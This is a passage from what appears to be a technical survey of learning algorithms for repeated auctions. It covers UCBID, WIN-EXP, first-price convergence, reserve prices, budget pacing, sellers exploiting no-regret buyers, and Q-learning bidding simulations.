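The problem remains when rival bids vary. Achdou, Cappé and Garivier (2020), in *Efficient Algorithms for Stochastic Repeated Second-price Auctions*, simulated this method with items worth 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and a highest rival bid drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The method's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions. The first item won is worthless 70% of the time, and the bidder then bids 0 and stops learning, as before.

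### Overbidding in order to learn

Weed, Perchet and Rigollet (2015), in *Online learning in repeated auctions*, avoid the trap by adding a bonus to the average. Their algorithm, UCBID, bids 1 in the first auction and after that bids

b_t = min(average of the values seen + √(3·ln t / (2w)), 1),

where w is the number of auctions won so far. This is an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest true average that is still plausible given what the bidder has seen. After a worthless first item, the bonus is 1.02, so the algorithm bids 1 again. If it keeps losing, ln t grows while w stays the same, so its bid rises until it wins and gets another look at the item.

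UCBID therefore overbids at first, and its bid falls as it wins more auctions. How far the bid falls depends on the rival bidders. The table gives approximate bids for an item with an average value of 0.5, ignoring random variation in the values it observes.

| Auctions so far | Rival always bids 0.3 | Rival bids uniformly from 0 to 1 | Rival always bids 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
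| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.60 |

Against a rival who always bids 0.6, the learning bidder's bid never approaches 0.5. Once the bid drops below 0.6, the bidder loses until the slowly growing bonus lifts it back above 0.6. By the millionth auction, the bidder has won about 2,070 times, at an average loss of 0.1 each. Its average regret per auction goes to zero even though it keeps bidding too much. To settle on the true average, a bidder has to keep winning, which requires rival bids below v in a steady share of auctions.

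Weed and colleagues bound the regret in two steps. First, the chance that the bid is below v in round t is at most 1/t², so the bidder underbids fewer than two times on average over the whole run. Second, as in the theorem on redrawn values, the rest of the argument deals with the likely case, in which the bid is at least v and exceeds it by no more than two bonuses. Overbidding then costs at most √(6·ln T / n) on the n-th win, which adds up to a regret of at most about 2√(6T·ln T) over T wins. If no rival bid ever falls within Δ above v, overbidding costs nothing once two bonuses are smaller than Δ, and the bound becomes 3 + 12·ln T/Δ. In the example with a rival bid of 0.3, Δ is 0.5, and the bound after 10,000 auctions is 224.

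These bounds hold for any rival bids, including ones chosen to hurt the bidder, as long as they are independent of the bidder's current value. The algorithm doesn't need to see the rival bids. If the highest rival bid is drawn from the same distribution every time, regret depends on how often that bid falls just above v. When the chance that it falls between v and v + u is at most proportional to u, as with a uniform distribution, regret is of order log² T. Weed and colleagues also prove that no strategy can guarantee regret below order log T.

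Achdou and colleagues found a gap in the proof of the log² T result that matters when v, the item's average value, is small. Their corrected bound has an extra factor of 1/F(v), where F(v) is the probability that a truthful bid wins. If v is 0.01 and rival bids are uniform, a truthful bidder wins one auction in a hundred and so learns the item's value slowly.

They also improved UCBID's bonus, which allows for the most variation possible in values between 0 and 1. The value of a click that leads to a sale 1% of the time varies much less. Their version, kl-UCBID, accounts for this, and at v = 0.01 the main term of its bound is about 25 times smaller.

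A simpler fix is to bid 1 for a while and then switch to bidding the running average. Achdou and colleagues' version, ETGstop, switches once the running average is very unlikely to fall below half the true average, and gives up if the item looks nearly worthless. ETGstop does well when the item is valuable. But for the least favorable value, any such two-phase method has regret at least of order T^(1/3), while kl-UCBID's regret is at most of order log² T.

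### When bidders see the rival bid after losing

UCBID assumes that the average value stays fixed. Weed and colleagues also give an algorithm, ExpTree, for values and rival bids that follow any pattern. ExpTree needs the highest rival bid from every auction, including those the bidder loses.

*Learning to Bid Without Knowing your Value* (Feng, Podimata and Syrgkanis, 2017) uses the same information in a method that covers many auction formats. After a win at price m, the bidder knows what every bid above m would have earned, since each would have won the same item at the same price. After a loss, it knows every bid below m would have earned zero. The paper's algorithm, WIN-EXP, is a version of EXP3 that updates all of these bids at once.

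Its regret is at most 4√(T·ln k) for k possible bids. With 101 bids and 10,000 auctions, that is about 0.086 per auction, which is twice Hartline's bound for a learner who sees what every bid would have earned and far below the 0.57 for EXP3. Not knowing one's value therefore adds little regret if one can see the rival bids. Feng, Podimata and Syrgkanis consider such feedback realistic for search advertising, because search engines offer bid simulators that estimate the clicks and costs of other bids.

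| Algorithm | Bidder's values | Rival bids | Must see the rival bid after a loss | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBID | Independent, with a fixed average | Independent of the current value | No | 3 + 2√(6T·ln T), or less |
| ExpTree | Any | Any | Yes | 4√(T·ln(1/Δ°)) |
| WIN-EXP | Any | Any | Yes | 4√(T·ln k) |

Here Δ° is the width of the range of equally good bids around the best one, as marked out by the rival bids.

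Because WIN-EXP is so general, it doesn't necessarily learn to bid truthfully. Like multiplicative weights, it doesn't distinguish between bids that always give the same result. If the rival always bids 0.3 and the average value is 0.5, WIN-EXP ends up choosing evenly among all bids above 0.3, which average about 0.65. UCBID approaches 0.5 in the same auction because its bid is an estimate of the value. But WIN-EXP also works in first-price auctions, where bidding an estimate of the value would earn nothing.

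### When winning lowers the value of the next item

In all of these models, winning one item doesn't change what the next one is worth. In advertising it often does, because a person who has just seen an ad is less likely to respond to it again a minute later. A bidder then has to consider how a win affects the value of later items.

For example, suppose a company needs one software license, worth 1 to it, and can buy it in either of two auctions. In each, the highest rival bid is uniform between 0 and 1, and the winner pays that bid. If the company loses the first auction, it can bid 1 in the second and earn 0.5 on average. Winning the first auction is therefore worth only 0.5 more than losing it, so the best opening bid is 0.5. This plan earns 0.625 on average, compared with 0.5 from bidding 1 at the start.

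Heymann and Sakhi (2026), in *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values*, study a bidder whose value k(τ) rises with the time τ since its last win. The best bid is

k(τ) + V(0) − V(τ),

or zero if that is negative, where V(τ) is the expected future profit of a bidder who last won τ ago. A win resets the clock to zero, so V(τ) − V(0) is the future profit it gives up. One can still call this bid truthful, since it is the most the bidder would be willing to pay once later auctions are taken into account. But it is lower than the item's immediate value, and the bidder can't calculate it without estimating how high rivals will bid in the future. With a fixed average value, UCBID needs no such estimate.

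Heymann and Sakhi's algorithm is also optimistic. Each episode is a sequence of auctions for the same user's attention. In each one, the algorithm plans with a high estimate of the item's value and a low estimate of the chance of winning, which both raise its bids. If the value curve and the distribution of rival bids consist of straight segments with known breakpoints, regret over N episodes is of order log N, apart from smaller factors. For smooth curves in general, it is of order N^(1/3). This holds even if the bidder sees only the total value of each episode, but it assumes that rival bids always come from the same distribution.

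They also prove that a bidder with no bonus eventually bids almost optimally, provided its bids don't shrink to zero. This is consistent with the example of the stopped bidder, because in their model every positive bid has some chance of winning.

Patard, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *DynamAuction*, measured how much the difference matters in simulated second-price auctions where ads shown close together wear out the user for the rest of the campaign. Over 1,000 test campaigns averaging about 48 auctions, they compared several ways of bidding:

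| Method | Average profit per campaign |
|---|---|
| Plan ahead by simulating later auctions | 4.33 |
| Bid 40% of the estimated immediate value | 3.68 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 2.97 |
| Bid the exact immediate value | 2.82 |
| TD3 (reinforcement learning) | 2.01 |
| SAC (reinforcement learning) | 0.71 |

The planner had an advantage because it ran its simulations on a copy of the environment, so it didn't have to learn how users tire. The three reinforcement learning methods had to learn by trial and error, and two of them did worse than bidding the immediate value. One of the three TD3 training runs ended with a bidder that never bid.

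### Several learners who don't know their values

UCBID's general regret bound still holds when the rivals are learners too, as long as each bidder's values are independent of the others'. But low regret doesn't make these bidders truthful. Suppose two UCBID bidders have average values of 0.8 and 0.5. A losing bidder's bonus grows until it wins again, so the two bids stay close together. The bidder with the higher average wins nearly every auction, and its bid falls toward 0.8. The other wins only about 230 of the first million auctions, so its bonus is still about 0.3 and it bids about 0.8, well above its average value of 0.5.

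The seller therefore gets about 0.8 per auction, compared with 0.5 under truthful bidding, and the high bidder makes no profit. As in Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions, the runner-up has little regret because it almost always loses, but here its bid stays too high forever instead of too low. The result depends on the same two bidders meeting every time. If the runner-up also regularly faced rivals who bid less than 0.5, it would keep winning and its bid would approach 0.5.

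Feng, Podimata and Syrgkanis simulated search advertising auctions with 20 bidders and three ad positions, in which four of the rivals were also learning. WIN-EXP had lower regret than EXP3, whether those rivals used WIN-EXP or EXP3. The study measured only regret, so it doesn't show whether bids approached average values.

Results for rational bidders are more complete. In *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning*, Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan (2014) assume that each bidder treats the overall distribution of rival bids as fixed, which is reasonable in a large market. The best bid is then the bidder's current estimate of its value plus the expected benefit of observing that value once more. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to a bidder, its value never changes, and two auctions remain, each with a price of 0.6. Winning the first reveals the value, and half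 the time this leads to a profit of 0.4 in the second. The information is worth 0.2, so the bidder should bid 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 in the first auction.

If everyone else follows this rule, a bidder's loss from also following it goes to zero as the number of bidders grows. The rule describes bidders who already know how to weigh information against cost, and the result doesn't show that learning algorithms would arrive at it. Bidders' need to learn also affects how a seller should set a reserve price, because a high reserve gives them less reason to find out what items are worth. In Iyer and colleagues' numerical examples, a seller who accounts for this gains up to 15–30% more from a reserve price than one who ignores it.

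The seller can also take over the learning by deciding who gets the items and collecting reports of what the items were worth. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2020) measures how far such a seller falls short of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves pricing with known values, counting losses to the bidders, the seller and total welfare. Over T rounds, the shortfall is at least of order T^(2/3), even if every bidder reports truthfully. The paper's algorithm comes close to this limit, but gives bidders a reason to be truthful only in the long run.

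## Auctions in which the true value is not the best bid

In a second-price auction, a bidder that settles below its true value has not found its best bid. In many other situations, a successful learner should end up bidding below its value. This happens when its own bid sets the price it pays, when its current bids affect the seller's later prices, or when its budget is too small to buy everything worth buying.

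### First-price auctions with redrawn values

In a first-price auction, truthful bidding earns nothing, because a truthful winner pays what the item is worth to it. A lower bid earns more per win but wins less often. Suppose two bidders draw their values uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rival always bids half its value. The rival's bids are then uniform between 0 and 0.5, so a bidder with value v who bids b, up to 0.5, wins with probability 2b and earns 2b(v − b) on average. This is largest at b = v/2, so both bidders bidding half their values is an equilibrium.

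For more general cases, *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) gives the equilibrium bid as the average highest rival value, given that this value is below the bidder's own. With n bidders and uniform values, the bid is (n − 1)/n times the bidder's value. With two bidders and a probability density proportional to the value, it is two thirds of the bidder's value.

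Feng and colleagues prove that two mean-based learners whose values are redrawn uniformly each round reach this equilibrium after a long enough exploration phase. Against a rival who bids at random between 0 and 1, a bid of b earns b(v − b) on average, so the best bid is again half the value v. Exploration therefore leads each learner to the equilibrium bid. On a grid of H levels, half the value, rounded up to the grid if necessary, earns at least 1/(2H²) more per round during exploration than any other bid, or 0.005 more with ten levels.

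The proof is harder than the one for second-price auctions because no bid is dominant. If the rival always bids 0.1, a bidder with a value of 0.8 should bid 0.2 rather than the equilibrium bid of 0.4. The equilibrium bid can therefore lose some of its lead after exploration, which can't happen to the truthful bid in a second-price auction. This makes the guarantee weaker. Its failure term grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so any fixed exploration phase eventually guarantees nothing. With ten levels, keeping that term at 1% up to round ten billion takes about two billion rounds of exploration, compared with 7.7 million for the second-price auction.

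### First-price auctions with fixed values

When values stay fixed, the price in a first-price auction tends toward the second-highest value. Suppose the high bidder's value is 1, the runner-up's is 0.5, and bids move in steps of 0.01. The high bidder should then bid 0.5 and the runner-up 0.49. If the runner-up always bid 0.3, the high bidder would cut its bid to 0.31, and the runner-up could then win at a profit by bidding more. In a second-price auction, the high bidder has no reason to cut its bid, so a runner-up who bids too low gains nothing by bidding more.

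Hon-Snir, Monderer and Sela (1996), in *A Learning Approach to Auctions*, study bidders who choose the best reply to their rivals' past bids, which amounts to following the leader with full feedback. They prove that, from some round on, the bidders repeat one equilibrium. The same holds if bidders remember only a limited number of recent rounds. The theorem assumes that all bidders bid below their value and keep their previous bid as long as it is still a best reply.

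Without the second rule, bids may never settle. In one example, the values are 9 and 5, bids are whole numbers, and the bidders cycle through (5, 4), (5, 4), (5, 1). The runner-up loses whatever it bids, so it has no reason to prefer 4 to 1. But if it bid 1 in more than four of every seven rounds, the high bidder would earn more by bidding 2 than by bidding 5.

Deng and colleagues extend the analysis to all mean-based learners, with no exploration phase. They find that the outcome depends on how many bidders share the highest value. With whole-number bids below each bidder's value, the possibilities are:

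| Values | Long-run bids of the bidders with the highest value |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | All bid 9 |
| 10, 10, 9 | Both bid 9 |
| 10, 10, 7 | Both bid 9 or both bid 8 |
| 10, 7, 7 | Bids need not reach an equilibrium |

The proof removes low bids one at a time. Suppose two bidders value the item at 10. When the rival bids 0, a bid of 0 ties and earns 5 on average, while a bid of 1 wins and earns 9. When the rival bids 1, a bid of 0 earns nothing and a bid of 1 earns 4.5 on average. Both learners therefore stop bidding 0. Once they have, a bid of 2 beats a bid of 1 in the same way, and so on up to 8. The argument stops there because, against a rival who bids 8, bids of 8 and 9 both earn 1 on average. With three such bidders, a three-way tie at 8 earns each only two thirds on average, while a bid of 9 earns 1, so they all move to 9.

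The learners need no exploration phase because each of these steps gives them a strict incentive to raise their bids, unlike the ties in a second-price auction.

In Deng and colleagues' counterexample, three bidders with values of 10, 7 and 7 use follow-the-leader learning, and their bids cycle through (7, 6, 1), (7, 1, 6) and (7, 1, 1). The third combination is not an equilibrium, since the high bidder could have won with a bid of 2. The bids never settle, but the high bidder wins every round and pays 7, so the seller still gets the second-highest value.

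Kolumbus and Nisan prove more generally that if two mean-based no-regret learners settle into any long-run distribution of bids, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and the average price is close to the other's value. The no-regret property alone would not ensure this. For example, if both values are 1 and the bidders tie at 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often, they are in a coarse correlated equilibrium with an average price of only 0.46. Mean-based learners would leave this equilibrium because they would stop bidding 0. A bid of 0.01 wins outright in the rounds where a bid of 0 ties and does no worse in the others, so it earns about 0.12 more per round on average.

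Users of these agents therefore effectively face a second-price auction, so they have no lasting reason to misreport their values. In the earlier example, a user with a true value of 0.4 profited by reporting 1 against a rival's 0.5. Here that user would still win, but would pay about 0.5.

Users of learning bidders can gain by misreporting their values when a first-price auction sells two ad positions. Suppose two bidders each value a click at 1 and the lower position gets half as many clicks. Outbidding a rival who bids x earns about 1 − x, while bidding 0 takes the lower position for free and earns 0.5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, bids climb together to about 0.5, drop to near 0, and climb again. Using formulas that fit these simulations but were not derived from theory, which they were unable to do, they calculate that one user should report as high a value as possible and the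 other about 0.54. The seller then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both users report truthfully.

### Gradient and no-swap-regret learners

The result on prices for two bidders assumes that the bids settle, and Deng and colleagues' positive results require a tie for the highest value. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) removes both conditions for a different learning algorithm, online gradient ascent. After each round, this algorithm shifts its bid probabilities slightly in the direction that would have raised its average payoff, then adjusts them so they are valid probabilities again.

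If the two bidders with the highest values use it and no other bidder overbids, the average price ends up at most two bid steps below the second-highest value. When the highest value exceeds the second-highest by more than two steps, the average price converges to the second-highest value. Both results are about averages over time, so the bids may keep changing.

Another approach is to require low swap regret, a stronger condition than low regret. It means that a bidder would have gained little from any rule that replaced every instance of each bid with some other bid. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) shows that when such learners bid in steps of 1/k, the average price comes within about 3/k + ε of the second-highest value after at most on the order of k⁵/ε² rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 10 million rounds for k = 10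 and ε = 0.1, but 100 trillion for k = 100 and ε = 0.01. In the paper's experiments, prices rose faster than this bound guarantees.

Bürgermeister and colleagues study gradient learners whose values are redrawn. They compute the set of all long-run outcomes consistent with a regret condition that gradient learners satisfy, rather than following particular runs. In many cases, this set shrinks toward the equilibrium as the grid of values and bids gets finer, even for distributions where ordinary low regret allows outcomes far from equilibrium. They have no general proof of convergence.

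### Reserve prices learned from past bids

Even in a second-price auction, truthful bidding can be a mistake if the seller uses the bids to set the reserve price in a later auction. Suppose a bidder has a value of 0.8 in each of two auctions. In each, it faces a different rival, who bids truthfully and whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. The first auction has no reserve, and the seller sets the reserve in the second at half of the bidder's first bid.

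| First bid | Average profit, first auction | Reserve in second auction | Average profit, second auction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.560 |
| 0.64 | 0.307 | 0.32 | 0.269 | 0.576 |
| 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.540 |

The best first bid is 0.64, or 80% of the true value of 0.8. Bidding slightly below 0.8 costs almost nothing in the first auction, because the rival's bid seldom falls in the small gap, but it always lowers the reserve in the second. The second bid doesn't affect any later price, so the bidder should bid 0.8. If the first bid set the reserve for the next ten auctions instead of one, the best first bid would fall to about 0.23.

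The seller gains almost nothing from the reserve. Over the two auctions, it would earn 0.96 on average without a reserve. With the reserve, it would earn 1.04 if the bidder were truthful, but it earns only 0.966 when the bidder bids 0.64.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, study bidders who draw new values each round from a distribution the seller does not know. They show that a common reserve price based on everyone's past bids gives bidders a reason to bid below their values. They propose setting a personal reserve for each bidder using only the other bidders' past bids, so that bidders cannot lower their own future reserves by bidding low.

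A bidder could still gain by bidding too high, which would raise its rivals' reserves and knock them out of later auctions. To prevent this, the seller offers the item only to the highest bidder and keeps it if that bidder's bid is below its personal reserve. Suppose two bidders bid 0.7 and 0.5, and their personal reserves are 0.75 and 0.4. The item then goes unsold. If the seller offered it to the second bidder instead, that bidder would profit from having pushed up its rival's reserve. Under this rule, the seller's average revenue approaches what it could earn if it knew the distribution and used Myerson's optimal auction.

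The method needs at least two bidders with similar value distributions. If one bidder's values tend to be much higher, a reserve based on the others' bids will be too low for that bidder. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that the loss grows only with the square of the difference between the distributions, so small differences cause little loss.

Their bidders look ahead, unlike the learners in earlier sections. Regret is calculated with the reserves held fixed, so in the example above, a learner that minimizes regret does not count the lower reserve that follows a bid of 0.64 as a benefit of that bid.

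### Budgets and bids that scale with value

A bidder with a limited budget may have to pass up profitable items in order to afford better ones. Suppose a bidder with a budget of 0.5 faces four second-price auctions, and the highest rival bids are as follows:

| Item | Value | Price | Value per unit spent | Bid at 60% of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.60 (wins) |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.36 (wins) |
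| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.54 (loses) |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.30 (loses) |

The best plan is to buy A and B, for a profit of 1.1. If D comes up first, a truthful bidder buys it, earns 0.1 and cannot afford anything else. To spend the budget well, the bidder should buy every item whose value per unit spent is at least some cutoff. A cutoff of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, means buying whenever the price is at most 60% of the value, which is the same as always bidding 60% of the value. The same factor applies to every item because a unit of budget is worth the same whichever item it buys. When the budget is large enough to buy everything profitable, the cutoff is 1 and the bidder should bid truthfully.

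The bidder does not know future prices, so it has to learn the factor, which is called pacing. One simple rule, which engineers call a proportional controller, sets a target amount to spend per auction. It lowers the factor after the bidder spends more than the target and raises it after the bidder spends less, in proportion to the difference. In Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, one bidder uses this rule against a strategic rival who knows the rule and also has a budget. Values are redrawn each round. Both bidders want to win as much value as possible and do not care about leftover money, so their factors may exceed 1 when their budgets are large.

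The rival may do better by changing its behavior over time, for example by spending heavily for part of the auctions and saving for the rest. Fikioris and colleagues compare the rival's winnings with the most it could win this way if the learner responded perfectly to each phase. They prove that no strategy, however often it changes, beats this benchmark by more than order T^(2/3) over T auctions, so the advantage per auction goes to zero as T grows.

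This limits how far the rival can exploit the learner's slow reactions, but the benchmark may favor the rival. The result also requires that the learner's value, when it is not zero, not be extremely small compared with the rival's. Otherwise, the rival's extra gain can grow almost in proportion to T. For first-price auctions, the guarantee holds only if the learner is restricted to bidding a common factor times its value, which may not be its best strategy.

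### Sellers who exploit a learner

A seller who knows how a buyer learns can choose auctions that make the buyer overpay. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* studies a single mean-based buyer whose value changes every round. For example, suppose the value is 1 in a quarter of rounds, 0.5 in another quarter and 0.25 in the remaining half. With any fixed reserve, the seller earns at most 0.25 per round. Suppose the seller instead runs a first-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 for 10,000 rounds and then 0.25 for 20,000 rounds. The buyer has full feedback and buys when indifferent.

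| Buyer's value | Share of rounds | Bid in the first 10,000 rounds | Bid in the next 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 50% | does not buy | 0.25 |

When its value is 1, the buyer keeps bidding 0.5 long after a bid of 0.25 would be enough to win. By round 10,000, the bid of 0.5 leads the bid of 0.25 by 5,000 in total payoff. The lower bid then closes the gap by only 0.25 per round, so it needs all of the remaining 20,000 rounds to catch up. The seller earns about 0.29 per round, 17% more than with the best fixed reserve. This would not work in a second-price auction with no other bidders, because the price would drop to 0.25 as soon as the reserve did.

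*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* proves that when overbidding never benefits the buyer and the buyer never overbids, the seller's best strategy is a first-price auction with a reserve price that falls over time. Depending on the distribution of values, the seller can earn arbitrarily many times the revenue from the best fixed reserve.

If the seller may also tempt the buyer to overbid, it can take nearly all that the items are worth to the buyer. Suppose it gives the item away for 5,000 rounds to anyone who bids 1, then charges them 1 for it in the next 5,000. A buyer with a constant value of 0.5 gains 2,500 in the free rounds and then loses 0.5 per round, so its total payoff from bidding 1 stays above zero until the last round. A mean-based buyer therefore keeps bidding 1 and ends with no profit. It also has no regret, because not bidding would have earned zero too. A buyer with a value of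 0.3 would give up after about 2,143 rounds at the high price, having paid what its 7,143 items were worth to it. The paper's auction switches from free to expensive at different times for different bids, so it works for any distribution of values.

A more careful learner could also check whether it would have earned more by copying the bids it made at a different value. In the first example, when the learner's value was 1, no fixed bid would have beaten 0.5 in hindsight. But copying the bids it made when its value was 0.5 would have earned it 20,000 instead of 15,000, counting all 30,000 rounds at a value of 1. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* gives an algorithm that also keeps this kind of regret low. Against that algorithm, the seller's best strategy is to post the optimal fixed reserve in every round.

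*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* shows that any no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights, can resist such a seller if the bidder uses it to learn a single rule in which higher values never get lower bids, instead of keeping separate totals for each value. For example, the rule might be to bid 0 for the lowest 50% of the bidder's values, 0.25 for the next 25% and 0.5 for the top 25%. The algorithm adjusts these shares according to how much a small increase in each would have raised the bidder's average payoff.

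The proof compares the seller's revenue in each round with that of some truthful auction and shows that the total excess over all rounds is at most the bidders' total regret. Since no truthful auction earns more than Myerson's optimal one, the seller's average revenue cannot stay above that level. If n bidders use multiplicative weights with K + 1 possible bids, the total excess over T rounds is at most of order n√(T log K). The seller may use any formats in which a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. Each bidder needs to know the distribution of its own values to translate the shares into bids.

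*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) points out that a bidder in a first-price auction does not need to randomize. In each round, a deterministic rule from values to bids is enough to keep regret low and hold the seller to Myerson's revenue. In general, a no-regret learner has to be unpredictable. The rule likely suffices here because the bidder's value is itself random, so the seller cannot predict the bid even if it knows the rule.

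## Simulations of bidding algorithms

Most of the convergence theorems so far concern learners that judge a bid by its total past payoff. Many other algorithms give recent payoffs more weight, or use a neural network to apply what they learn at one value to other values. Few theorems cover these algorithms, so researchers run them against each other in thousands or millions of simulated auctions.

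### Q-learning with two equal bidders

Q-learning is a standard method of learning by trial and error. The bidder keeps one estimate for each possible bid of the profit that bid will lead to, including profit in later auctions. After each auction, it changes only the estimate for the bid it just made:

new Q(b) = (1 − α)·Q(b) + α·(payoff + γ·max Q).

Here α is the learning rate, max Q is the highest estimate for any bid, and the discount factor γ sets the weight given to future profit. The bidder usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random.

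In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two such bidders who both value the item at 1 and choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. For each auction format, they ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. In the second-price auction, both bidders settled on 0.95, the equilibrium of a single auction. In the first-price auction, where the equilibrium bids are just as high, bids averaged only 0.24 and varied widely between experiments.

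The chance of a random bid starts at 2.5% and shrinks quickly, so each bidder makes only about 125 random bids in a million auctions. Most experimenting comes from the starting estimates, which are higher than any profit the bidder could earn. Every bid the bidder tries therefore earns less than estimated, and the bidder moves on to another. By a rough calculation, this phase lasts tens of thousands of auctions.

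The low first-price bids disappear if each bidder learns after every auction the lowest bid that would have won. The bidder can then update all its estimates at once, and bids rose to about 0.9 in 500 simulations. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price.

### What the design settles in advance

The second-price design makes it much easier for simple algorithms to learn to bid as high as their values, because the bidders have equal values and the highest available bid is 0.95, just below those values. The result is therefore weaker evidence of such learning than it looks.

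If one bidder bids 0.95 and the other bids 0.3, the second earns nothing, but it could tie by bidding 0.95 and earn 0.025 per auction on average. Any bidder who keeps losing can gain by bidding 0.95, so the equilibrium at 0.95 is unique. It is also strict, meaning that either bidder would earn less by changing its bid. If a bid of 1 were available, bids of 1 and 0.3 would also be an equilibrium, because the loser could then only tie at a price equal to its value. Banchio and Skrzypacz chose the grid to rule out such ties.

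With unequal fixed values, the loser has no such incentive. Suppose the high bidder has a value of 1 and has settled on 0.95, and the runner-up has a value of 0.5. The runner-up earns zero from any of the 18 lower bids. Each time it makes the bid with the highest estimate and loses, that estimate falls by 0.05%, so another bid soon has the highest estimate. In the long run, the runner-up rotates through all 18 bids, which average 0.475.

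The runner-up's average bid of 0.475 happens to be close to its true value, but the average would be the same if its value were 0.2. If the high bidder sometimes bid less than 0.95, the runner-up would occasionally win at a loss and stop making some of its highest bids, but nothing would lead it to bid its true value in particular. Kolumbus and Nisan found the same problem when they simulated bidders with unequal fixed values, although those bidders used other algorithms and could not overbid.

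Banchio and Skrzypacz say the most interesting question they leave open is what happens when bidders have unequal values or use different algorithms. Francesco Decarolis, Gabriele Rovigatti and two co-authors, who also wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (2024), have simulated a second-price auction with three unequal bidders. Xu and Zhao report in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) that updating every estimate after each auction made bidding less competitive in those simulations, though it made bidding more competitive in the first-price auction with equal values. Xu and Zhao note that the auction with unequal bidders has several equilibria, and they leave open which one the algorithms reach.

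### Why first-price bids stay low

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations for the difference between the two formats. One is that only the second-price auction has a dominant bid, meaning one that is best whatever the rival does. To test this, they simulated auctions with no dominant bid, in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. The bidders still always reached the equilibrium when most of the weight was on the losing bid, but they reached it less often as the weight shifted toward the winner's own bid.

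A second possible explanation, that fewer experiments succeed in a first-price auction, seems to explain little of the results. If both bidders bid 0.35, a bidder gains by raising its bid to any higher level in a second-price auction, but only up to 0.65 in a first-price auction. When random bids were restricted to the levels just above and below the current one, which removes most of this difference, the results barely changed. Failure to discover low bids doesn't explain the second-price results either. When second-price bidders started at 0.4 and experimented enough, they moved to the equilibrium, while first-price bidders kept their bids low.

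Banchio and Skrzypacz favor an explanation based on how winners adjust their bids. In a second-price auction, a winner earns the same with any bid above its rival's, so it has no incentive to bid lower. In a first-price auction, a winner does best by bidding just one step above its rival. Suppose both bid 0.3 and one moves up to 0.35. The other starts losing, tries different bids and eventually also settles on 0.35. Each now earns 0.325 per auction on average, down from 0.35. Their estimates of what a bid of 0.3 earns still reflect the earlier, higher earnings, so both try to return to it. A bidder who could see the rival's bid would lower its estimate for 0.3, because that bid would now lose every time.

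To test this account, they biased the algorithms toward low bids by having bidders sometimes choose the lowest bid whose estimate was close to the best estimate. Bids then tended to end up below the equilibrium in both formats. So even with equal values, bidders in a second-price auction may not reach 0.95 if their algorithm favors low bids.

### How convergence time depends on the payment rule

Xu and Zhao agree that first-price bids stay low for a long time, but prove this is temporary. Their theorem covers two Q-learners that have the same value and whose highest possible bid is slightly below that value, under any mixture of first-price and second-price payment. If the learners keep making random bids, however rarely, they spend nearly all their time at the equilibrium in the long run. Without random bids, they could stay at any pair of equal bids forever.

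The time bidders take to reach equilibrium depends on the payment rule and on how they explore. Xu and Zhao let the winner pay w times its own bid plus (1 − w) times the rival's, and counted how many exploratory bids the pair needed to reach the equilibrium. When each exploratory bid was the best reply to the rival, the pair needed one under the second-price rule (w = 0) and more than 10,000 under the first-price rule (w = 1). The count grew roughly exponentially with w, by a factor of about 2.5 for each increase of 0.1. When bidders explored at random, the logarithm of the count grew exponentially with w.

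They therefore disagree with Banchio and Skrzypacz about the cause. In their view, convergence is slow mainly because bidders experiment with bids that are too high. Suppose both bid 0.3 in a first-price auction and each estimates that bid's worth at 35, which is 0.35 per auction divided by 1 − γ. A bidder that always won at 0.8 would earn 0.2 per auction, worth 20. But if it tries 0.8 once, the update gives

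0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.99 × 35) = 20.74.

The estimate rises even though the bid did badly, because the formula assumes that the bidder will go back to its best bid. When the two bidders later start outbidding each other, inflated estimates like this one lead them to try high bids that earn less than estimated, and both fall back to lower ones. Each cycle lowers the inflated estimates, and further random bids raise them again. In a second-price auction, trying 0.8 against 0.3 earns 0.7, so the high estimate is justified.

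For the same reason, a higher discount factor γ makes convergence much slower when the winner pays mostly its own bid, but has little effect when the winner pays mostly the rival's bid.

### Other algorithms, budgets and goals

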